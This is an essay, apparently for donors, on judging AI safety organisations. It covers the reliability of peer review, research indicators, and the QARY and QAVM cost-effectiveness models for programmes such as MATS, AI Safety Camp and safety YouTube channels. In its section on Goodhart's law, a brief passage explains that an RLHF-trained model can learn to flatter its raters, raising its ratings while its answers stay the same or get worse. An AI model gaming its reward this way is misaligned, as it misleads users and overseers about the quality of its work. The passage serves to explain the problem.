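Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the scores were far less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant about 54 per cent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations at all.

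The two results are compatible. In the reanalysis, a 10-point difference in score corresponded to a difference of about 96 citations on average. Citations varied much more than that from grant to grant. In the full dataset, the median grant had 116 citations and the mean was 291, with a standard deviation of 574, because a few grants did extremely well. An average difference of 96 is easy to detect across 100,000 grants but very hard to see when comparing only two. The NIH can therefore improve its overall results by following the scores, but a similar rating would be of very little help to a donor choosing between two good organisations.

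Both analyses also measured success in papers and citations, so they show how well one indicator predicts another, but not whether the most cited research improved health the most. Citations may be an even weaker guide to benefit in alignment, where a well-cited paper can increase the risk.

Experts cannot predict much if they do not agree. Statisticians describe agreement by reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k independent reviewers has reliability

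R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, estimated how many reviewers it takes to evaluate grant proposals reliably. They had 412 scientists each read three of 48 proposals, so every proposal had about 26 reviews. Three reviewers together had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed least about a proposal's significance, which is what donors most want to know. Reaching 0.5 on significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers, depending on how one defines reliability.

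*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found no agreement among 43 reviewers who assessed a set of 25 applications. The scores seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but they differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses they saw into a score, so one might give a 3 where another would give a 5. This is a good reason for a donor to have the same expert assess every organisation under consideration, and to ask for the weaknesses as well as the score.

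The finding of no agreement is easy to over-read because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero*. If every proposal is good, there is little real difference for reviewers to agree about. Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability at above 0.6 across the full range of applications to the NIH and to another US review body. All 48 proposals in the study by Forscher and colleagues had also won funding eventually, although the NIH had rejected half of them at first. Their figure of 0.2 is therefore probably lower than it would be for proposals of more varied quality.

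A more recent Norwegian study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), started from 134,991 reviews at four funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. A single reviewer's reliability was roughly 0.2 to 0.3. At the three smaller funders, it would take 8, 9 and 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewers whom the funders had picked for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15 per cent more than others, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. Habitual harshness or leniency explained only about 3 per cent of the disagreement, so correcting for it would not help much.

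If one reviewer's rating has a reliability of 0.25, the combined rating of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.5, and that of nine has 0.75. So when a donor asks three alignment researchers about an organisation, their combined opinion is about half noise, assuming they are as reliable as the Norwegian reviewers and form their views separately. In a field this small, researchers often don't form their views separately, because they have heard the same opinions from the same people. Three experts who agree after talking to one another may give the donor little more information than one expert would.

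The average score can also be a poor guide. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that funders who rely on it tend to pass over novel ideas, which seldom get high ratings from everyone. Suppose three experts give one project 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and another 10, 10 and 1. Both average 7. If a few projects account for most of the value, the divisive project may be the better bet, but the donor should first find out why one expert gave it a 1, because the concern that the work will speed up dangerous AI is more serious than the concern that it is pointless.

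Organisations can game experts' judgements too, by suggesting referees who like them. Referees may also have received money from the same funders or hope to work at the organisation. A named expert who gives reasons in public risks their reputation by judging badly, but may also hold back criticism of colleagues. Donors can find such judgements in grant write-ups and comments on research posts, or ask experts directly.

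### Staff and track record

Many funders look for people they consider exceptional and give them money. Larks saw a lot of merit in this but thought funders did it too much. He worried that it favoured people who talk well and people the funder already knows. With his background in investment, he put more weight on past results.

Reviewers find people easier to judge than ideas. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, the applicant was the part of a proposal they agreed on most, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. This may be because they were counting publications and earlier grants, which different people would count in much the same way. Such a count could be perfectly reliable and still fail to predict how the next project will go. Counting earlier grants also favours people who have won them before, whether or not they deserved them.

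The most useful part of an organisation's track record is what its current staff have done with a similar amount of money. A lead researcher's old papers count for less if they were on another subject, or if the co-authors who did most of the work have since gone elsewhere. Staff pages, Google Scholar profiles and old versions of the organisation's website show who has joined and left. Larks found organisations much keener to mention new arrivals than departures, so a donor should ask about departures directly. An organisation can most easily inflate this indicator by adding famous advisers who do no work.

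### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Alignment researchers know this problem from RLHF, which relies on people's ratings because people usually prefer good answers. But people also like flattery, so a model can learn to flatter them, which raises its ratings while its answers stay the same or get worse.

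Research organisations face the same pressure. If a funder notices that its best grantees score well on a safety benchmark and starts to pay for higher scores, groups studying a hard problem with no benchmark have a reason to drop it. Others can tune their models to the kind of question in the test. The easiest way to raise scores may be to start from a more capable model, since Ren and colleagues found that scores on some supposed safety tests rise with general capability.

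A donor can partly correct for this. Suppose that across many models, each extra point of general capability goes with two extra points on a safety benchmark. An organisation reports that its method raised the safety score by 12 points, but the model it used was also 5 points more capable than the one it started from. The usual trend accounts for 10 of the 12 points, leaving 2 that might be due to the method. A better option is to ask for a comparison of the same model trained with and without the method.

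The relationship between a model's general capability and its benchmark score has to be checked for each benchmark and each generation of models. The 2021 paper "TruthfulQA", which introduced a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, found that larger models gave more false answers. A developer could not have improved its score on that test simply by building a bigger model of the same kind.

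A large funder that looks at citations can change how organisations do research, and so can many small donors who follow the same published ranking, but one small donor who checks citations privately will not. Using several indicators makes gaming harder, particularly if the donor also reads two or three papers closely and asks the organisation which of its projects failed, because an organisation that can name only successes has either been very lucky or is leaving something out.

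The table ranks the indicators by how close they are to a reduction in risk and, separately, by how easily an outsider can observe them. A rank of 1 means the closest or the easiest. The ranks are rough judgements and will not fit every case.

| Indicator | Nearness to the effect | Ease of observation | Where to look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by AI developers or governments | 1 | 7 | System cards, government evaluations, contacts at the company | May change no decision, or speed up AI development |
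| Follow-up work by others | 2 | 5 | Papers that cite the original and use its method | A whole group of researchers can pursue the wrong question |
| Judgements of named experts | 3 | 6 | Grant write-ups, public comments, direct questions | Experts disagree about which good work is best |
| Citations | 4 | 1 | Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar | Reflect attention and the size of the audience |
| Peer-reviewed acceptance | 5 | 2 | Conference proceedings, journals | Reviewers rarely consider AI risk |
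| Papers per dollar | 6 | 3 | Organisation's website, tax returns | Treats trivial and important papers alike |
| Staff quality and track record | 7 | 4 | Staff pages, publication lists, references | Favours established and well-connected people |

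## Can training programmes be compared by the research they add?

A training programme's graduates are easy to count, but they differ from one another even more than papers do. One may spend decades on AI safety while another takes an unrelated job, and some would have become safety researchers without the programme. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned a set of models that try to account for these differences. The models estimate how much extra research each programme leads to, measured in a single unit, and divide that by the programme's cost.

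### The quality-adjusted research year

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), one QARY is a year of full-time work, or 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field. The scientist works at peak productivity, today, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). Three weights convert other people's work into this unit:

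- **Researcher type:** a scientist's hour counts as 1, a professor's as 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1.
- **Ability:** the average machine learning researcher counts as 1, and someone whose hour is worth twice as much counts as 2.
- **Relevance:** adversarial robustness counts as 1. The Center gives 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, and 100 to research on making models averse to power. Topics with little bearing on safety get 0.

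The modellers follow each participant for 60 years from the start of the programme:

QARYs per participant = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

They calculate this once for the world with the programme and once for the world without it, and subtract the second from the first. The programme's benefit is the sum of these differences over all participants. Its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

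The simplest example is an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and staying one until year 60. With the programme, they would work on adversarial robustness. Without it, they would work on something irrelevant to safety, which counts as zero QARYs. The programme therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per $1 million. The chance of becoming a scientist is the same either way, so all of this value comes from changing what the students would research.

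### The summer course, step by step

The Center used to run MLSS, a summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates. The modellers started from the simple example and replaced its assumptions a few at a time:

1. **Cost and numbers.** The course has a budget of $330,000. With the simple example's 1.16 QARYs per student, it adds 64 QARYs, or 190 per $1 million. This implies about 55 students at $6,000 each.
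2. **Careers.** Students have to pursue safety research seriously, and then get into a good PhD programme or find a research job. Estimating these odds with and without the course, and weighting the jobs by type, raises the total to 90 QARYs, or 270 per $1 million.
3. **Ability and relevance.** The modellers rate the students slightly below average, at about 0.9, but expect the course to move some of them to topics with high relevance weights. The total rises to 340 QARYs, or 1,000 per $1 million.
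4. **Time.** Beginners are less productive, some people leave AI, and later research counts for less. This leaves 6.4 QARYs, or 19 per $1 million.

The last step divides the course's result by about 50. It lowers the estimate for a scheme that pays undergraduates stipends for safety research by almost the same factor, from 18,000 QARYs per $1 million to 340. The stipends are about 18 times as cost-effective as the course both before and after the adjustment. A donor can therefore trust the ratio between two similar programmes more than either figure.

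### A six-thousandfold spread

The same models also cover events for professional researchers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The full set of results runs from 4.7 QARYs per $1 million to 29,000:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high-school students, with a scholarship) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
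| Funding a PhD student for five years (baseline) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year (baseline) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize competition) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
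| Prize for research on power aversion (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| NeurIPS safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Most of the spread comes from the cost per person. The published figures imply that the Atlas Fellowship took about 110 students at roughly $80,000 each, while the social attracted about 310 people at $17 each. The fellowship therefore cost nearly 5,000 times as much per person. The estimated benefit per person is similar, at about 0.4 QARYs for the fellowship and 0.5 for the social.

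The social plausibly did more good per dollar. Its guests were already researchers, and some were professors, whom the model counts as ten scientists each, while high-school students are many years from doing any research. But half a research year per guest is a lot for one evening, especially as the modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A reader who examined the code found that the social was supposed to raise the average relevance of the guests' research by 25 per cent. Nearly all of that increase came from one number typed in by hand, and the reader asked where it came from. The code also divided the total effect by 400 guests, although the model assumed about 310.

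Even if the estimate for the social is right, a donor with $1 million can't buy 29,000 QARYs, because that would take about 190 more socials, all as good as the first. The modellers think socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes, so they don't recommend spending everything on the programme at the top of the table.

The hypothetical prize shows how much the results depend on the relevance weights. It is the same as the Trojan Detection Challenge except for a slightly smaller award and a topic that the Center considers ten times as relevant, and its cost-effectiveness is 25 times as high. A donor who thought the two topics equally important would see little difference between the competitions. The modellers calculate that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. To estimate the programmes' effect on participants'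 research topics, they asked the people who ran the programmes what they believed, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They admit that this method is not robust enough for such an important number, and recommend comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

### Research now or research later

The models use a research discount rate of 20 per cent a year, which means that research starting a year from now counts as 20 per cent less valuable than research starting today. The modellers argue that new fields often grow exponentially at first, so an additional researcher has far more influence in a field of three people than in a field of 300. They think mechanistic interpretability might now have 20 per cent more researchers if it had started a year earlier. They also consider a rate of 30 per cent plausible, and someone who expects dangerous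 AI soon would want a higher rate. Others believe that the most useful safety research will require more advanced AI models than exist today, so they would value later research more and use a negative discount rate.

The effect compounds, so at a discount rate of r, research done t years from now is worth (1 − r)ᵗ as much as research done today. An undergraduate halfway through a degree might finish a PhD in eight years. At a 20 per cent discount rate, a year of their research then would be worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a year of research today. For someone who thinks research gains 20 per cent in value every year, it would be worth 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, years of research today.

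This changes the order of the table, putting the Trojan Detection Challenge slightly ahead of the undergraduate stipends, at 390 QARYs per $1 million to 340. Suppose, for simplicity, that the professionals do all their additional research now and the students do all of theirs in eight years. With no discounting, the stipends would produce about 2,000 QARYs per $1 million and the challenge would still produce 390. With the preference for later research, the stipends would produce about 8,700. The stipends would be ahead at any discount rate below about 19 per cent.

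In the full model, both groups' research is spread over whole careers, and at very low discount rates the stipends overtake even the social. The rate matters much less when comparing two student programmes, because both produce researchers at roughly the same time. The student group is an exception because some of its members are already doing PhDs, so it ranks first among the student programmes at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

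A donor can mostly ignore the discount rate when choosing between two undergraduate courses, but to choose between a course and a conference workshop, they have to form a view on when research will matter most. The modellers' argument from early growth is weaker now that the field employs hundreds of people, but the argument from urgency may be stronger.

### Guesses, baselines and conflicts of interest

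The Center for AI Safety commissioned the models, chose weights that reflect its own worldview and ran several of the programmes. This is a clear conflict of interest, although the Center's own summer course scored lower than paying a PhD student. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship, which came last, were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme. The modellers say they tried to compensate by leaning towards optimism about outside programmes where they were very unsure.

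The quality of the inputs is a bigger problem. The modellers describe most of them as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", later adjusted for consistency and for differences between the Center's staff and outsiders. Readers asked how the modellers had estimated the effects on people's careers, and which numbers came from evidence such as participant surveys rather than from the Center's opinions. Readers also found the two baselines confusing, because one scientist appeared to do 84 years of research in a single year.

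One of the modellers explained the figure in the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The imaginary scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on trojans, which have a relevance of 10, so the year starts at 100 QARYs. Discounting and slightly lower productivity reduce this to 84. The PhD student also starts at 100 QARYs a year, but is half as productive, has a type weight of 0.1 and works for five years at an average discount of about half. This gives 12.5 QARYs, or between 8 and 9 with more precise numbers.

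How the training programmes compare with the baselines depends on the assumed ability of the scientist. If the scientist were of average ability, rather than ten times the average, the baseline would fall from 170 QARYs per $1 million to 17, slightly below the summer course. Another reader checked the published code for the tenfold figure and found every ability setting equal to 1. Donors shouldn't conclude from the table that the course was worse than funding researchers directly unless they are confident they can find researchers as exceptional as the hypothetical ones.

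QARYs also give no credit for anything except research. A graduate who leaves research to draft AI legislation or become a politician counts as a loss. The Atlas Fellowship in particular had broader aims than producing safety researchers. The modellers accept this limitation and suggest setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other kinds of benefit. They preferred QARYs to estimates of risk reduction because an organisation can check how many researchers it has influenced and what they work on, whereas estimating how research affects risk requires much stronger assumptions.

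The lowest relevance weight in the published examples is 0, so a graduate who speeds up dangerous AI counts the same as one whose career has nothing to do with AI. Donors who worry about this harm would have to add negative weights themselves, which they can do because the code is public.

### AI Safety Camp and the cost of a new researcher

A simpler approach is to divide a programme's cost by the number of new researchers. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* does this for a programme that puts newcomers into teams for a few weeks under a research mentor. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and two of Arb's directors had taken part in the camp. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and organisers could comment on a draft.

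Arb surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of them, about a tenth, replied. To reduce the bias from who chose to reply, it also looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project and any work that followed from it. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

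In the survey, four of the 24 respondents considered the camp pivotal in starting alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6 per cent. Arb settled on 5 to 10 per cent and gave this range a 70 per cent chance of being right for future camps. Eight people is a small number, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 per cent.

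The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. The combinations are:

| Annual budget | Cost per new researcher if 10% convert | If 5% convert | If 1.6% convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | about $37,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | about $187,000 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 uses the two middle estimates. The last column follows from Arb's most pessimistic reading of the survey, but is not in Arb's assessment.

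None of these rates measures what participants would have done without the programme. The camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, and someone who first publishes after a camp might have done so anyway. Several programmes could also each count the same person as a success. For example, one commenter on the assessment left a job, spent four months on a camp project while taking an online course, attended MATS twice and became an independent researcher.

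Arb compared the cost of a new researcher with the cost of supporting an existing one. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $80,000 for a year of research and $53,000 for a year of training. A new researcher, at around $40,000, costs about half as much as a year's funding for an established one, but that figure excludes the new researcher's later salary. If a university or government pays the salary, the original funder gets the later research free. If the original funder pays it, the new researcher's project will displace the weakest project that would otherwise have received a grant. Holton guessed that new researchers were the better investment, but accepted that this would be wrong if the field was short of money rather than people. Arb did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work.

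In a comment under the assessment, someone who appears to have worked on it tried to connect it with the QARY models. They assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten QARYs of research, which comes to 333 QARYs per $1 million, and called this similar to the estimate for MLSS. But the final estimate for MLSS is 19, and although one earlier stage gives 270, none gives 333. The closest match is 340, the final estimate for the undergraduate stipends. That scheme is formally called the ML Safety Student Scholarship, so the commenter probably confused it with MLSS.

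Another commenter pointed out that a career can't be worth ten discounted years, because at a discount rate of 20 per cent even an endless one adds up to only five (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5). Many of the camp's graduates also become engineers, who each count as a tenth of a scientist. Arb Research's defender recalculated, valuing ten years of work at 4.5 discounted years and counting only half the graduates, and got about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before graduates start research would reduce that to about 38.

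That is twice the score of MLSS, but the two figures still aren't comparable, because the calculation gives every graduate's research a relevance of 1. If the graduates work on topics that the Center rates at 10, the camp's score rises to 380, higher than that of every student programme in the table. Changing this one assumption can therefore shift the comparison by a factor of ten without any new information about the camp.

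### MATS and its alumni

MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes. It reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and 10 per cent have founded safety organisations or teams. In an appeal for its 2026 programmes, MATS also gave its marginal cost, $40,800 for each additional fellow. Most charities don't provide this figure.

The missing number is the share of fellows who would be working on AI safety if they had never attended. With that, a donor could calculate:

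cost per additional researcher = cost per place / (share working on safety − share who would have been anyway)

An additional researcher costs $51,000 if no fellows would have entered the field without MATS, $102,000 if 40 per cent of fellows would have, and $204,000 if 60 per cent would have. The calculation assumes that extra fellows do as well as past ones, which may be too optimistic if MATS has already admitted its strongest applicants.

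Nobody seems to have measured what share of alumni would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that Chris Clay assembled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and publicly asked for help in finding this out, apparently without result. It calls MATS one of the most transparent programmes it audited, but criticises the programme's alumni survey because only 46 per cent replied, there was no comparison group, and MATS combined "possibly" and "probably" into one category when it reported counterfactual effects.

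The audit gives particular weight to the 30 per cent of alumni who said they would have taken part without a stipend. Their answer is better evidence about the stipend than about the programme as a whole. People that keen may well have found another way into the field, but the answer shows only that they didn't need the money, and they might still have needed the mentors.

About 21 per cent of the people Clay profiled had attended at least one other fellowship, so several programmes could claim credit for the same researcher. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5 per cent worked for leading AI companies outside their safety teams, and a donor might count these alumni against the programme that trained them.

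In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Most respondents worked at AI safety organisations. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper limit on its impact.

These kinds of help differ in how much research they add. A fellow who becomes more skilled can do better research. A better CV or reference may only help them get a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have got. But it adds research if it helps an organisation choose a better candidate, or persuades it to fill a post it would otherwise have left empty. The earlier alumni survey has some direct evidence on speed and quality, with 10 per cent of alumni telling MATS that the programme had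 brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 8 per cent that it had made their publication much better.

MATS could estimate the missing share much better by following the applicants it narrowly rejects. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers. Mentors ranked their applicants and put the next-best on a waiting list. If 80 per cent of those who just got in work on safety two years later, compared with 60 per cent of those who just missed out, the programme's effect on such people is about 20 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 80 people in each group, so MATS would probably have to combine several cohorts. People near the cut-off are also the ones an additional donation would bring in. A donor could make a large gift conditional on such a study. The method would suit AI Safety Camp less well, since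 one commenter remembered it accepting 80 per cent of applicants in 2018.

### If AI does more of the research

All these estimates assume that safety research will need human researchers for years to come. So does the usual argument for training, which *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* calls the multiplier effect. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for the rest of their life can almost double their own impact. If AI systems take over much of the research within a few years, the friend will contribute much less.

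The loss depends on how soon a trainee can start. The table shows how many years of research done today a career is worth at a discount rate of 20 per cent, if human research stops adding anything after a cut-off date. These dates are invented.

| The trainee starts research | No cut-off | Cut-off in 10 years | Cut-off in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| In 2 years | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
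| In 6 years, after a PhD | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

A cut-off in ten years changes little for people who can start soon, because the discount rate already removes most of the value of later years. A cut-off in five years halves the measured value of a trainee who starts in two years and reduces it to zero for a trainee who takes a PhD first. The five-year cut-off therefore favours programmes for people who can already do research over programmes for undergraduates.

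Automation can also make researchers more valuable while people are still needed. If AI tools doubled the output of the trainee who starts in two years and faces the five-year cut-off, that trainee would be worth as much as before. Whether the tools help a particular trainee that much depends on their skills.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some teams at leading AI companies said AI had "completely changed" how they worked within three years. Experienced engineers used the tools far better than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and more people who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems. MATS presents these as impressions rather than measurements. When a commenter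 asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

The interviews also revealed a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even where money was available. If organisations can't take on more juniors, a programme that trains more of them may mainly increase competition for the same jobs. A donor should ask what recent graduates are doing now, since the careers of people who graduated in 2022 are weak evidence of demand in 2026. Programmes that develop research judgement, or turn experienced researchers into mentors, look more promising than those that mostly teach people to run experiments. MATS itself plans a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

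Automation is already changing the costs of training researchers. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power over 12 weeks. For the autumn, it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. The monthly stipend is about the same, but the computing budget has nearly doubled and is now larger than the stipend. The cost of training a researcher therefore includes more and more machine work, so donors can't directly compare it with the cost at a programme without a computing budget.

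## How can communication and policy work be compared?

A QARY measures only research, so it excludes the value of a video that persuades voters or a briefing that improves a law. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) proposed a separate unit for videos. They started with YouTube because anyone can watch the videos and look up the view counts, whereas policy work is less visible and technical research is harder to assess. Both are connected with Manifund, where videos about AI safety are among the most popular projects, so they had some stake in the result.

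### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the number of minutes people watched. The other three are weights, which donors can change to suit their own views:

- **Audience:** a person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. Most audiences should score around 1 to 10, but a video watched only by the US president could score a billion.
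- **Fidelity:** this covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. If a donor would swap two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.5.
- **Alignment of message:** the message a donor most wants to spread scores 1 and its exact opposite scores −1. A donor who mainly wants people to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give that call 0.5.

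Abramovitch used creators' own viewing statistics where he could get them. For the rest, he used a script to collect view counts and video lengths, and assumed that people watched 33 per cent of each video.

Costs include the creators' time at a market rate, even if they worked unpaid. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, had spent $100,000 on his videos and about a year of his own time, valued at another $100,000. Income from advertising and sponsors reduces the cost. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost an estimated $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, which reduced its net cost to $250,000 and tripled its score. If it broke even, its net cost would be zero and its score infinite, even though it might have no use for a donation. Abramovitch concedes that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

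The calculation for Miles is simple. Abramovitch had not managed to reach him, so he assumed that ten years of videos had cost $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. The script estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles's audience has a weight of 12, his fidelity is 1 by definition, and his message counts as fully aligned:

31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 / $1 million ≈ 379 QAVM per dollar

The weight of 12 came from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and Miles was the first name everyone mentioned. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

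Abramovitch and Chen conclude that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. By comparison, paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube and advertising during the Super Bowl would each buy about 8. If the Super Bowl's mostly American viewers count for three times the world average, its figure rises to 24 QAVM.

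The comparison favours the channels because their figure includes quality weights, while the figures of 8 and 10 do not. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, by the San Francisco workspace Mox, gives an unweighted return of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is still 15 times the return on paid promotion. Mox uses this figure to argue for paying 20 new creators to make videos for three months, but new creators may do much worse than established channels. A commenter on the study pointed out that anyone judging video-making as a whole must include the channels that collapsed or never found an audience. If half the new creators found no audience and the other half matched the average of 120, the return would be 60 viewer-minutes per dollar.

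### Errors in the data and disputes over weights

The study included the YouTube channel and TikTok account of Trazzi, who had asked for an AI safety GiveWell. He replied that it had undercounted his TikTok minutes by a factor of about ten. The study had also put his costs at $24,000, although he had done only four weeks of work on a grant of $2,000 a week. Using his own count of minutes and a cost of $8,000, he calculated 389 QAVM per dollar instead of 18.

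Both numbers are almost certainly viewer-minutes without the quality weights. The study gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a total weight of 0.1, so he would have needed 31 million viewer-minutes from $8,000 to score 389 QAVM per dollar. He later reported 4.15 million minutes for the whole summer, and this time he compared the 18 with an unweighted figure.

Abramovitch defended counting unpaid time, since creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, which at $2,000 a week comes to $26,000. Trazzi was willing to use that cost, provided the minutes were right. The table shows how much of the change comes from the data and how much from the weights:

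| Data used for Trazzi's TikTok account | Viewer-minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar with the study's weight (0.1) | QAVM per dollar with Trazzi's weight (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's original figures | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Trazzi's minutes, cost of $26,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |
| Trazzi's first recalculation, cost of $8,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |

Correcting the minutes raises the score about ninefold, and anyone with access to the account's statistics can check the minutes. The $8,000 figure is closer to what funders had paid for the clips so far, but $26,000 is a better guide to what more clips will cost once the creator expects a salary.

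Trazzi's weight raises the score another tenfold, and statistics can't be used to determine whether he is right. But discussion led him to correct one mistake. He first gave his clips a fidelity of 0.9. Neel Nanda objected that people scrolling through TikTok rarely engage properly with what they see, and Trazzi then noticed that the study had given Cognitive Revolution only 0.5. He halved his figure to put both on the same scale.

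He also thought the study's total weight of 0.2 for his YouTube channel was far too low, because Cognitive Revolution, whose weight was about 12 times as high, had republished one of his interviews. His own estimate was 2.7, and Nanda agreed that 0.2 seemed unreasonable. Abramovitch and Chen consider it normal for audience weights to range from 0.1 to 100 and fidelity weights from 0.01 to 10, so together these two weights can change a score by a factor of a million.

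Other entries also had data problems. Trazzi pointed out that the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast used the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel. The podcast had about 1 million views, and about 12 million came from three videos about killer drones and nuclear war. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel. If the $500,000 cost covered only the podcast, as Trazzi suspected, the entry compared the podcast's cost with the whole channel's audience. Trazzi also doubted that people watch a third of a long podcast, because viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched an average of 12 per cent.

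Miles's own corrections were even larger. He reported 46.4 million minutes from his channel's statistics and estimated another 97 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. These figures would raise his score about fifteenfold, to roughly 5,700 QAVM per dollar. However, the $300,000 excludes his unpaid time, which the study counted for other creators, and whatever Computerphile spent on its videos. With the original cost of $1 million and only his own channel's minutes, the score is 557.

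Correcting the data alone therefore changed one entry by a factor of nine and could change another by a factor of up to fifteen. A donor should ignore a twofold difference between channels unless both have supplied their own minutes and costs. With reliable data, the donor can try several plausible sets of weights and see whether the same channel ranks first each time.

### Counting actions instead of minutes

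Under the formula, an hour of video counts 30 times as much as two minutes. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, because a good video makes its most important points first. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. This implies that an hour is worth about 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, which he considered close enough to 30 for a first estimate.

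Michael Dickens thought the value of a view might rise only with the logarithm of the minutes watched, which would make the hour worth about four to six times as much. He also ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217 views per dollar, six times as many as the next channel, while Miles had 7. When Dickens used the geometric mean of views and minutes, TikTok fell to fifth. The study's finding that short clips are less cost-effective therefore depends heavily on counting minutes.

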